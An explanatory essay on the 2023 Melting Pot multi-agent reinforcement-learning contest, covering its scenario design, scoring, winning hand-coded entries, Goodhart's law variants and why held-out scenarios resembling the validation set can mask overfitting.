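# How entrants exploit the score in multi-agent evaluation when test scenarios resemble validation scenarios

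## Background: testing agents among other agents, and Goodhart's law

Multi-agent evaluation tests an AI system by placing it in an environment with other decision-makers and measuring how well it does. Researchers use it for abilities that only show when a system interacts with others, such as cooperating, following a convention or resisting a cheat. In a multi-agent contest, entrants build agents (programs that observe the environment and choose actions), and the organisers supply the other players and rank the entrants by score. The ranking is informative only if high scores come from the ability the organisers meant to test. Entrants can also score highly by fitting their agents to the particular players they practised against, or by exploiting a weakness in the scoring rule.

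### Why the other players matter

Stag Hunt, a standard example from game theory, shows how much an agent's score can depend on its partners. Two players each choose to hunt stag or hare, without knowing the other's choice. If both hunt stag, each earns 4, but a player who hunts stag alone earns 0. A player who hunts hare earns 2 whatever the other does. If a share *p* of its partners hunt stag, an agent that always hunts stag earns 4*p* on average, which is 3.6 when nine partners in ten hunt stag and 0.4 when one in ten does. An agent that always hunts hare earns 2 in both cases, so which agent is better depends on the partners they are tested with.

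Trained agents run into the same problem. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) used these payoffs in a richer version of the game, in which eight players walk around a map and gather "stag" or "hare" tokens before they meet. They trained groups of agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward). In some groups each agent pursued its own reward, while in others the agents shared their rewards. For two of the learning algorithms, the sharing groups did about as well as the selfish ones when playing among themselves, but the sharing agents' scores fell towards those of an agent that acts at random when they played with strangers. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the sharing agents having learned only to cooperate, which let players who did not cooperate exploit them.

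### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, the test suite that came out of this work at DeepMind, separates the physical environment of a test from the players in it. The environment, called the *substrate*, consists of the map, the objects and the rules. In the substrate Clean Up, for instance, seven players pick apples in an orchard, and the apples stop growing unless somebody leaves to clean a nearby river. The agents under test form the *focal population*, and the players supplied by the organisers form the *background population*. A *scenario* combines a substrate with a particular background population and a set number of places for focal agents.

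The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, the average reward of the focal agents alone. With *m* focal players in a scenario, and $R_i$ for the total reward of player *i*, it is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i],$$

where the expectation runs over chance events in the game and over which individuals the organisers draw from each population. The rewards of the background players do not enter the sum, though their behaviour affects every term in it.

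Scenarios in *resident mode* have more focal players than background players, and scenarios in *visitor mode* have fewer. The mode affects payoffs even for agents as simple as the stag hunters above. Suppose eight players each meet every other player once, and all the background players hunt hare. If there are six focal players and all of them hunt stag, each earns about 2.9 per meeting, because five of its seven partners also hunt stag. If there are two, each earns about 0.6, because one of its seven partners hunts stag.

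Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, say that resident scenarios usually test whether a group's cooperation survives a minority of strangers. Visitor scenarios often test whether a newcomer can pick up the local convention. In one of them, four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve background players who all plant green ones. Berries ripen faster the more of the field carries a single colour, so the newcomers do best to plant green despite their preference. Entrants cannot prepare a fixed division of labour for such cases, because the organisers draw each focal player independently from the submitted population. An agent that can only clean rivers may be grouped with others that can only clean rivers.

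Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain why they focus on unfamiliar partners. A manufacturer does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or, some years on, most of the traffic. The fleet has to work in both cases, with drivers it never encountered in training. Agapiou and colleagues warn that without a test of generalisation, researchers may mistake agents becoming "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior" for progress. *Overfitting* here means gaining score from features of particular scenarios that do not carry over to the wider range the test should represent. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the same premise to agents built on large language models.

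Another argument for multi-agent testing was that new tests take less work to make. Building a new test environment for a single agent is about as much work as designing a computer game. In a multi-agent test, each agent's behaviour is part of the others' environment, so putting a new background population on an old substrate makes a new test. The designers train the background players with rewards for chosen events and link the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only when others are cleaning. The suite had just over 80 scenarios in 2021 and more than 250, on over 50 substrates, by the following year.

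### Training, validation and held-out scenarios

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their material into three sets. A system learns directly from the *training* set. Its developers use the *validation* set to compare versions and decide which to keep, and they leave the *held-out* set alone until the end. The third set is necessary because choosing between versions also fits the system to the validation set. If a team tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, it favours versions that happen to suit that set, so the winner's validation score overstates how good it is. The held-out score is free of that bias as long as the held-out set has played no part in any choice, but it is a fair estimate only for situations of the kind that set contains.

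In the original Melting Pot protocol, developers may train on the substrate as much as they like but may use the scenarios only for testing. Leibo and colleagues compare the scenarios to the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Agapiou and colleagues followed this rule in their own experiments and did not use the generalisation score to tune their algorithms' settings. The 2023 Melting Pot contest added a validation set. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that entrants could use the validation scenarios however they wished, and that the final ranking was based on other scenarios they had not seen.

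Melting Pot also deliberately trained "exploiters" on individual test scenarios to get a rough upper limit for the score there. The exploiter often got the top score, but in a number of scenarios it did no better than random play. This was sometimes because the background players were too strong to learn against, and sometimes because the game required cooperation and the exploiter was a purely selfish learner. So access to the test does not guarantee a good score, at least for an algorithm learning by itself. A human entrant has the advantage of being able to watch the games and rewrite the agent.

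### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Such a measure is a *proxy* for a quality that nobody can measure directly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that overfitting also fits this pattern. The score on a limited sample is the proxy, and performance on new cases is the goal.

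*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its basic model, a regulator has a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold on *M*, much as a contest organiser does.

The *regressional* variant arises from noise alone. If *M* is *G* plus a random error, selecting for high *M* also selects for large errors. When an entry leads the leaderboard after a handful of games, part of its lead comes from a lucky draw of partners. If ability and error are normally distributed with equal spread, an entry that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the size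 of the noise can discount the score accordingly.

*Extremal* failures occur when selection favors scores so extreme that the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds. In a shared orchard, for example, larger harvests may be associated with restraint among ordinary entries, while the very largest harvests come from agents that drive everyone else out. These failures are harder to foresee because data from ordinary entries do not show that the relation will break down.

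In the *causal* variant, somebody acts on a feature that accompanies the goal but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length: if informative answers tend to be long, a system that rates answers may come to rate longer ones higher, and selecting by its ratings then yields longer answers that are no better. Likewise, if organisers award points for meeting many partners because good cooperators used to do so, they will get agents that meet more partners but cooperate no better.

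The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with its own aims. Entrants who know that only their own agents' reward counts can write agents that take reward from the organisers' players. Manheim and Garrabrant count the "cobra effect" as adversarial. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. They model the bounty as a term added to what the breeders already wanted, and a prize for the highest score likewise adds to what an entrant already wants.

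An online essay, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. It also notes that only the adversarial variant is defined in terms of agents, while the others, except perhaps the causal one, are defined statistically. This matters for contests because an entrant who games the score has to do it through one of the other mechanisms, so a single exploit can be both adversarial and extremal.

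El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and *strong* when it does harm. In their model, where the error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal fades among the top scorers, but extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which huge errors are rare but not negligible, the correlation can turn negative. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed cases, they suggest that even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 can mislead anyone who selects more narrowly than the top 14 per cent. A contest selects only one winner, and its scores plausibly resemble the heavy-tailed case if a loophole is worth far more points than any honest improvement.

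Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for the harmful pattern in small artificial decision problems. For each problem, they drew a "true" reward and a proxy, then optimised the proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then dropped. The effect was common but far from universal, though the figure depends on how they drew the problems and proxies. It can't be used as an estimate for contests, where people deliberately look for flaws in the proxy.

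### Three gaps between a score and what it should measure

A good contest score can mislead in three ways. An entry's validation score may differ from its held-out score, and organisers can compute this gap directly. The held-out score may also differ from the entry's performance over the full range of situations the test should represent. Finally, the test may measure something other than the quality the organisers want, however many situations they try.

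We can't infer anything about the other two gaps from a small first gap, as an example from Stag Hunt shows. Suppose the organisers want agents that do well whatever the share of stag hunters around them, with every share from none to all equally likely. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the partners hunt stag in both the validation and the held-out scenarios. The two sets contain different individuals with the same habits. An agent that always hunts stag then earns 3.2 on each set, so the first gap is zero. Over the full range it earns 2, the same as an agent that always hunts hare. A more capable agent, which works out what the others are doing and chooses the better hunt, would earn 2.5 over the full range. But it also earns 3.2 on the held-out set, so it ties with the agent that always hunts stag.

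Wider coverage would separate those two agents but would not close the third gap. If 40 per cent of the partners hunt stag, hunting hare earns the focal agent 2 and hunting stag earns it only 1.6 on average, so a ranking by focal return favours hare. Counting both players' rewards reverses the order, because the pair earns 4.4 on average if the focal agent hunts stag and 3.2 if it hunts hare. Ranking by focal return therefore rewards the wrong choice if the organiser wants agents that are good for the whole group, and adding more scenarios of the same kind would not change that.

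The third gap has appeared in practice. In one of Melting Pot's cooking scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues found that an agent acting at random outscored every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of competent background players while the trained agents interfered with them. They still defend focal return as the main score because it is clear and works across the whole suite, whereas total reward, for example, is always zero in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. For practical uses they propose secondary measures, such as the return of the background population. The organisers of the 2023 contest also ranked entries by focal return, although they were interested, in the words of Trivedi and colleagues, in an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare".

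## The 2023 Melting Pot contest: design, results and the organisers' diagnosis

The Melting Pot contest ran from August to November 2023 as part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its organisers were researchers from MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work on cooperation between AI systems. The machine-learning competition platform AICrowd hosted the contest and listed $10,000 in prizes, half of it for first place. Trivedi and colleagues count more than 600 participants in over 100 teams.

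The organisers wanted to measure what they call cooperative intelligence, and they gave it a formal definition. Let *F* be an entrant's method for producing agents, so that *F(M)* is the focal population it produces for substrate *M*, and let *P* be a probability distribution over scenarios *S*. Then

$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}(F(M) \mid S)\, dP(S),$$

which is the focal per-capita return averaged over scenarios, with each scenario weighted by its probability under *P*. Since focal return leaves out the other players' rewards, cooperation comes in only through the choice of *P*: the organisers kept to scenarios in which an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting social welfare (the sum of all players' rewards).

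The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, went further and claimed that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return in these games. Ranking agents by focal return identifies the cooperative ones only if something like this stronger claim is true, and it was not true of every scenario that entrants received. In one scenario, a single focal player joins eight background players that do nothing. Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal player can earn a very high reward by taking advantage of them.

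### Four games and their background players

Entrants had to prepare agents for four substrates. In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry game described earlier, sixteen players replant berries to change their colour, and a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mix of three colours. Clean Up is the seven-player game with the apple orchard and the polluted river. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players gather tokens that stand for cooperation or defection and then meet in pairs. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*). In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from walls painted in their own colour, but they can also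 break through walls and eliminate a neighbour for the rest of the game.

The designers made the background players, or bots, in three steps. They first wrote rewards for the behaviour they wanted. This was much easier than the entrants' task because the designers could use information from inside the game program, including what other players were doing, while the agents under test had to work from images and the game's ordinary reward.

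The designers then trained each bot that had several behaviours by changing its goal at random intervals during play and rewarding it for following the current goal. The bots also had to behave as intended when they met agents built by strangers, so the designers trained some of them alongside bots that were likely to resemble an entrant's agents. In a rock-paper-scissors game from the wider suite, for example, specialists in each of the three moves trained with "free" bots that pursued only the game's own reward.

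The last step was quality control. Each candidate bot played 10 to 30 episodes (complete games) with a fixed set of other bots, usually some it had trained with and some it had not. The designers rejected candidates that did not do what they had been trained to do. A bot could pass this check and still be easy for a clever entrant to exploit.

Many of the resulting bots follow rules that fit in a sentence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, some bots cooperate until another player defects against them, then defect for the rest of the game. Others allow two or three defections first. In Clean Up, a "reciprocator" cleans the river when at least two other players are cleaning it, and a "suspicious" reciprocator waits for three. Someone who knows these rules can often work out a good response. In one scenario, two focal players join five suspicious reciprocators. Agapiou and colleagues explain that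 the focal players can stop cleaning once the bots have started, because the bots keep cleaning in response to one another.

### Rules and phases

AICrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* let entrants "implement, train, and design agents in their preferred manner", as long as the agents did not connect to outside resources during evaluation. Agents did not have to learn, so entirely hand-written programs were eligible. Agents could watch what others did but could not send each other messages. Each team submitted one population for each of the four games, and a population could consist of copies of a single agent.

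Trivedi and colleagues give these figures for the three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | What entrants received | Teams | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | Scores, plus the bots' code and details of their behaviour | 73 | 4 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | Scores only | 23 | 20 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out ones | No scores until the end | 23 | 80 | 8 |

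The 22 public scenarios were the contest's validation set. Nine were in Clean Up, six in the Prisoner's Dilemma game, four in Territory: Rooms and three in Allelopathic Harvest. Teams could submit two entries a day for scoring, and because they had the code, they could also run the scenarios on their own machines as often as they liked.

For the second phase, the organisers drew three held-out scenarios at random from each game. Entrants could not see these scenarios, but they received scores on them and could keep revising their agents in response. Trivedi and colleagues say this phase lasted ten days, which matches the dates first announced, 1 to 10 November, but AICrowd later moved the submission deadline to 18 November. The 12 scenarios from this phase were also among the final 51, so teams had already been able to use scores from nearly a quarter of the final set.

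In the final phase, teams could not submit anything new. Each chose up to three of its earlier entries, and the best result counted towards the ranking. If a team made no choice, AICrowd would take its three entries with the highest validation scores. The eventual winners had submitted one version of their Allelopathic Harvest agents that favoured red berries and another that favoured green. Under the best-of-three rule, a team with two such versions could select both instead of having to predict which would score higher in the final scenarios.

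The larger number of episodes made the final scores much less dependent on luck within the games. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so it is about 4.5 times smaller with 80 episodes than with 4.

Each phase had eight successful teams, but the counts alone cannot show whether performance carried over from the public scenarios to the hidden ones, because they may not have been the same eight teams each time. The field had also shrunk, so eight teams were 11 per cent of those in the development phase and 35 per cent of those in the final.

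### What a score of 1.0 means

Raw rewards differ greatly between games, so the organisers rescaled them. In each scenario, the worst of the baseline agents from Melting Pot 2.0 defined a score of 0 and the best defined a score of 1. With $R$ for an entry's focal per-capita return, the scenario score is

$$s = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

If the worst baseline earns 20 in a scenario and the best earns 120, an entry that earns 145 scores 1.25, and one that earns 10 scores −0.1. AICrowd averaged the scenario scores within each game and then averaged the four results, so each game counted for a quarter of the total however many scenarios it had.

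The baselines included several standard reinforcement-learning agents, a random agent, and the exploiters described earlier. Random play often set the 0 on the scale and the exploiter set the 1. A score of 1.0 was therefore quite hard to reach in many scenarios, because it meant matching an agent trained against the same opponents. It was easier to reach in others, such as the Clean Up scenario where three free riders join four focal players. The exploiter had done no better than random play there, so another baseline set the 1. The held-out scenarios were new in 2023, so the organisers presumably reran the older baselines on them to find the two end points.

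The best baseline also varied from one scenario to the next. A single baseline can score at most 1.0 overall, and only if it is the best in every scenario. An entry above 1.0 has thus outperformed each baseline on this average, although it may have done worse than some of them in particular games. The scale does not show how close an entry came to the best possible play. Trivedi and colleagues believe that most scenarios still leave plenty of room for improvement.

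The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the final scores of the 12 leading teams overlapped very little. The organisers also recalculated the ranking after discarding the top and bottom quarter of the results. The order stayed the same, but the gaps between teams were much smaller, which suggests that unusually good or bad episodes account for part of them. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a few games, though neither check tested whether another set of scenarios would have produced the same order.

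### A hand-written winner

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game and used no machine learning in its agents' decisions. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent walks to the nearest ripe berry. If it sees none, it turns the nearest berries of another colour red, and it fires at any green player that comes within range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, the agent prefers red tokens, which stand for defection, and approaches the nearest available player once it has collected at least two tokens of one colour.

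The rules for the other two games were more elaborate. In Clean Up, some agents cleaned and others only harvested. A cleaner left for the orchard if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it had recently seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for another). The public reciprocator bots start cleaning at the same numbers, although the match may be a coincidence. In Territory: Rooms, the agents used a search algorithm to find the shortest route to unclaimed walls. They stayed out of the background players' firing range and took advantage of the delay before an opponent could fire again. The team also gave its agents ways to distinguish teammates from background players.

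Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of this approach largely to repeated refinement. The developers watched how their rules performed in various scenarios, identified what went wrong and made targeted changes. It helped that the rules of all four games are fairly easy for people to understand. The organisers think trained agents might have had the advantage in more intricate games.

This explanation fits how the contest worked. A team that could read the bots' code and run the public scenarios at home could find a weakness, change a rule and see the effect. But the organisers arrived at the explanation afterwards and did not test it, for example by having a team write rules without access to the public scenarios.

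The accounts of other teams in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* give it some support. A team called MeltingTeam trained its agents by reinforcement learning and tried adding bots from the public scenarios to the training. This didn't help much and slowed the training down. The team also tried switching scenarios between episodes, but the size of the rewards varied so much that training became unstable, and the team gave up on the idea for lack of time. So access to the public scenarios helped teams that wrote rules by hand but did little for this team. This is only one case, and the team blamed part of the trouble on difficulties with its own implementation, so it can't show that learning systems in general gain little from validation scenarios.

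Another team, Tess-v1, steered its agents through reward shaping, which means changing what they earned reward for. Its agents in Allelopathic Harvest first earned 1 point for eating a berry, 1 for planting red and 1 for eliminating a player who planted another colour. The team found that the agents came to value attacking too highly, so it halved the reward for eliminations, raised the reward for eating and continued the training with a different mix of partners. This is also refinement by hand, but the team could influence the behaviour only indirectly and had to train the agents further before it could see whether a correction had worked.

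Qin and colleagues, who finished second, combined both methods. They trained one neural network to recognise the objects in each part of the image and others to choose actions. They treated the focal agents as a team in training, adding up their individual rewards and learning how much each agent's actions contributed to the total. They added some simple scripted players to the training so that the agents would not become too specialised against particular opponents. They also imposed hand-written "prior strategies". In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, for instance, each agent started out as either a cooperator or a defector and collected only the matching tokens. A mix-up of colour codes, which they discovered on the last day, ruined their results in Allelopathic Harvest.

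Entries like this one are hard to classify as either hand-coded or learned. The hand-coded agents also did not all play alike. The team monkey_king also wrote rules for every game, and its program identified objects from the colours of particular pixels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, its agents tried to cooperate and switched to defecting only after others had repeatedly defected against them. Some of the eight entries that beat the best baseline were learned. The contest shows that hand-written rules can win under these conditions, but a general comparison of the two approaches would need more than a handful of teams.

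### The organisers' three lessons

One of the three lessons Trivedi and colleagues drew from the results was that the hard-coded agents had overfitted to the focal objective more than the learned ones. The organisers had assumed that reinforcement-learning agents would not exploit the fact that only focal players' rewards counted. They had not accounted for hard-coded agents, and some teams found loopholes.

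MeltingTeam's account suggests that this assumption was less safe than it looked, even for learned agents. The team believed that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma game was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It trained its agents to cooperate with everybody because the two groups were hard to tell apart from images alone, and it left the more selective strategy for future work. The obstacle was technical, so a team with a better learning method would have had the same reason to exploit the scoring rule as entrants who wrote their programs by hand.

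The organisers also concluded that they should have evaluated the entries with several measures of social welfare. Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, and the ranking did not penalise this. The organisers write that additional measures would have been better at preventing antisocial behaviour and closer to their purpose.

The top two teams did extremely well in a few games and badly in others. The organisers say in hindsight that ranking entries on their scores in each game would have kept teams from winning this way. They add that the problem "might" also stem from final scenarios that were "more similar to the validation scenarios than anticipated", and they recommend more varied scenarios.

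The organisers were right to say only "might". Averaging across games is enough by itself to let a team win with uneven results. Similar scenarios could separately explain why rules that a team had tuned on the public set still earned points on the hidden one. To measure how much the similarity contributed, the organisers would have had to run the same entries on a deliberately different set of scenarios and compare the scores, but the contest had no such set.

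The organisers also intended the two sets to be alike, and write that they created the held-out scenarios "to ensure similarity with the validation set across relevant dimensions". The held-out scenarios came from the same distribution as the validation scenarios and varied in features such as the number of focal players, whether those players were residents or visitors, and whether the bots reciprocated, followed a convention or did a mixture of both. AICrowd told entrants in advance that the validation scenarios would come from the same distribution as the final test, and presented this as a useful guide to how their agents might perform in it.

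Only the degree of similarity can therefore have surprised the organisers. Part of the similarity may have come from the bots, which were either identical to those in the earlier Melting Pot papers or produced by the same process. Both sets of scenarios also used the same four substrates.

Drawing the validation and held-out scenarios from one distribution is normal practice in machine learning, and it follows from the organisers' definition of cooperative intelligence. If *P* is the range of situations that matters, both sets should be samples from it, and some resemblance between them is expected. This becomes a fault if *P* is narrower than the range the organisers care about. They seem to have concluded that it was. In their closing discussion, they describe several of the strongest entries as "overfitting too much despite the zero-shot generalization structure", meaning that the agents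 overfitted even though they had never practised with their partners in the final.

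## Why a test that resembles the validation set misses overfitting

An agent can overfit to its practice partners and still do well with new ones that behave in much the same way. The overfitting happens during development, when an entrant adjusts the agent to the validation scenarios. If the final scenarios resemble those, the entrant keeps most of the points it gained this way, and the organisers see little sign of overfitting.

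### How much of the tuning carries over

A small model makes this easier to see. It is purely an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that an entry's score on a set of scenarios is

$$\text{score} = g + a\,k.$$

The first term, *g*, is general skill, the score the entry would earn where none of its tuning helps. Tuning to the validation scenarios added *a* points to the entry's score on them, and *k* is the share of those points that the entry keeps on a given set. The value of *k* is 1 on the validation set and 0 on a set where the tuning makes no difference.

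Entry A has modest general skill (*g* = 0.9) and a lot of tuning (*a* = 0.5). Entry B has more skill (*g* = 1.1) and little tuning (*a* = 0.1).

| Set of scenarios | *k* | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 1 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Very similar test | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Halfway case | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Quite different test | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

A wins the test that resembles the validation set, and B wins the test that differs from it. The order changes at *k* = 0.5 because A gained 0.4 more than B from tuning, and half of 0.4 equals B's lead of 0.2 in general skill.

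Organisers who suspect overfitting will usually compare an entry's validation score with its held-out score. In the model, the difference is *a*(1 − *k*), which measures only the part of the tuning gain that failed to carry over. On the similar test, A's score drops by just 0.05, although 0.45 of its 1.35 points come from tuning. On the different test, the same agent with the same amount of tuning drops by 0.40.

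A small drop therefore has more than one explanation. An entry that falls from 1.40 to 1.35 could be A on a very similar test, or a far more capable agent, with a general skill of 1.35 and only 0.05 from tuning, on a test where no tuning carries over. Nobody can tell which from the two scores alone without knowing *k*. But as long as *k* is between 0 and 1, an entry must have gained at least as much from tuning as it loses on the test. This minimum is close to the true gain only if the test is very different from the validation set.

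The value of *k* also affects how entrants spend their time. Suppose a week of tuning adds 0.2 to *a*, while a week of work on general skill adds 0.1 to *g*. Tuning is the better choice if *k* is 0.9, since it adds 0.18 to the final score, but it adds only 0.04 if *k* is 0.2. Entrants in the 2023 contest had reason to expect a high *k*, because AICrowd had told them that the validation scenarios came from the same distribution as the final test, so they could tune heavily without intending to game the contest.

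Using a single *k* for everything is a simplification. An agent that has learned to find the shortest path around a map will benefit in every scenario on that map, but a rule that depends on how long a particular bot tolerates bad treatment will help only if the final includes bots that tolerate it for as long.

### What the contest's two sets had in common

The validation and held-out scenarios shared their four substrates and the method of building the bots. The organisers also made held-out scenarios for each class of scenario in the validation set, such as resident and visitor mode. The shared substrates are hard to fault, since Agapiou and colleagues explain that Melting Pot is meant to isolate generalisation to new partners. The shared method of building the bots is more of a problem, because the bots are supposed to be the new part of the test.

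The held-out scenarios varied in features such as the mode, the number of focal players and the type of bot. These features already varied in the public set, so entrants could see what was likely to change. In Clean Up, which has seven players, the public scenarios included every number of focal agents from two to six. The only mix of focal agents and bots they left out was one focal agent with six bots.

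Some entrants wrote separate rules for each group size. The team monkey_king had its Clean Up agents line up near the river at the start of a game and count their teammates. With two focal agents, one ate apples while the other switched between eating and cleaning. With three, one cleaned and two ate, and with four or more, one cleaned, one switched and the rest ate. These rules covered every group size possible in a held-out scenario with at least two focal agents. They work for any such group in Clean Up, so it would be harsh to call them overfitting, but they did not require the agents to handle a kind of variation that their developers had not foreseen.

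The list of public scenarios in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* shows how closely related many of them were:

| Game | Public scenarios | What the bots do (number of scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | Plant green (1), plant red (1), plant either colour (1) |
| Clean Up | 9 | Clean whatever others do (1), never clean (1), alternate between cleaning and eating (2), clean if enough others do (5) |
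| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | Always cooperate (2), always defect (1), cooperate until they have suffered a set number of defections (3) |
| Territory: Rooms | 4 | Attack (2), do nothing (2) |

The four Territory scenarios use two bot behaviours, each appearing once with the bots as visitors and once with them as residents. The last three Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios are even more alike. Their published descriptions differ only in how many defections make a bot retaliate: one in the first, two in the second, and one to three in the third.

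A simplified version of the game shows how an entrant can score higher by knowing these numbers. Suppose a focal agent meets the same bot *n* times, and the bot starts to retaliate after *t* defections. An agent that always cooperates scores 3 per meeting, for a total of 3*n*. An agent that always defects scores 5 in each of the first *t* meetings and 1 in each of the rest, for a total of *n* + 4*t*. With four meetings, cooperation scores 12. Defection scores 8 if the bot retaliates after one defection, 12 if after two, and 16 if after three.

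An entrant who practised mostly against the patient bots would conclude that defection raises the score, and would be right in any test with equally patient bots. Against bots that retaliate at once, the same strategy scores a third less than plain cooperation. Tuning can therefore make an agent worse, which in the model means a *k* below zero.

At least one team reasoned this way. Qin and colleagues, the runners-up, write in the appendix that the presence of bots with limited tolerance for defection encouraged them to defect.

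Tess-v1's training for Territory: Rooms may be another case. The team ran four copies of the game in parallel, and in three of them one agent explored the map while the other players did nothing. Bots also do nothing in two of the four public scenarios. The team may not have had those scenarios in mind, since training an agent among inactive players is an obvious first step, but part of what its agents learned would help in the final only if inactive or equally passive bots appeared there.

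The appendix describes only the public scenarios, but Melting Pot's release notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, give some details of the held-out ones. The notes list two mistakes in the contest's scenarios, both in scenarios whose numbers place them outside the public set. One was that scenario 6 in Territory: Rooms was identical to scenario 5, so the final contained at most 50 different scenarios and counted one of them twice.

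The other mistake was in Clean Up, where scenario 20 used a "nice" version of a bot called a "sanctioning alternator" instead of the ordinary one. Judging by its name, this bot alternates between cleaning and eating and also punishes other players. The public scenarios had bots that alternated, but none of their descriptions mentions punishment. The held-out set therefore seems to have contained at least one behaviour that entrants had not practised against, even if it was a variation on a familiar one.

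### The case for a similar test

Organisers have good reasons to draw the final test from the same distribution as the practice material. Doing so is fairer, because entrants can prepare only for what they know about. If the final differs in unannounced ways, the ranking depends partly on which differences the organisers chose and whose agent happens to suit them. Low scores on unusual scenarios are also hard to interpret, because the agents may have overfitted or the scenarios may just have been harder.

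There is also a mathematical reason. To predict performance on new cases from performance on a sample, learning theory usually assumes that both come from the same distribution and are drawn independently. Under this assumption, an entry's score on held-out scenarios limits how far its average over the whole distribution is likely to be from that score. For example, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and an entry averages 0.7 on 51 independently drawn scenarios, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that its average over the whole distribution is within 0.19 of 0.7. This holds however heavily the developers tuned the entry to the validation set, provided they did not also adjust it using scores on the held-out scenarios. The practice phase allowed them to do so for 12 of those scenarios.

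The contest fits these conditions only roughly. Scores could fall outside the range 0 to 1, and the organisers designed the scenarios class by class instead of drawing them at random. We also learn less from closely related scenarios than from independent ones. If an agent exploits a bot that retaliates after two defections, we learn little more from seeing it exploit one that retaliates after three. The 51 scenarios therefore amount to fewer than 51 independent tests, though it is unclear how many fewer.

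Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to the distribution the scenarios came from. Suppose that a fifth of the situations that matter are of a kind that never appears in the test. An entry that averages 0.9 on the other four-fifths could average anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92 overall, depending on where it scores between 0 and 1 on the missing fifth. Adding more scenarios of the familiar kind would make the 0.9 estimate more precise but would not narrow the range of possible overall averages.

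The organisers had broad aims for the contest. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an ability that an agent shows "with a wide range of other agents". A high score in the final is good evidence that an entry does well in four games against bots that one research group made by one method. To infer the broader ability from that score, we have to assume that these bots are representative of other agents, and we can't check that assumption with a test that uses only such bots.

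The validation set made the problem more serious. Agapiou and colleagues let researchers train their agents in almost any way ("anything goes") because they consider the evaluation rigorous enough to judge the results. But the 2023 entrants had the code for the public scenarios and could specialise their agents to them, which the original protocol ruled out. The final therefore had to detect this specialisation, and a test that resembled the validation set was less able to do so.

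A test can be both fair and varied, because two sets of scenarios drawn from the same wide distribution can have little in common. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma bots could tolerate anything from one to twenty defections, and some forgave a defector after a while. An entrant who had seen six scenarios from this range would know exactly how the organisers chose the bots in the final, but would be unprepared for most of them. In the model, *k* would fall even though the two distributions matched.

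When scenarios differ more, an entry's score varies more from one to the next, so the organisers need more scenarios to rank the entrants with the same confidence, which makes the contest more expensive to run. Validation scores would also be a poorer guide to the final. These drawbacks seem acceptable to me in a test of generalisation.

### Checking the organisers' diagnosis

Trivedi and colleagues did not measure how similar the test and validation sets were, so their diagnosis and any claim about how much the similarity helped particular teams remain conjectures.

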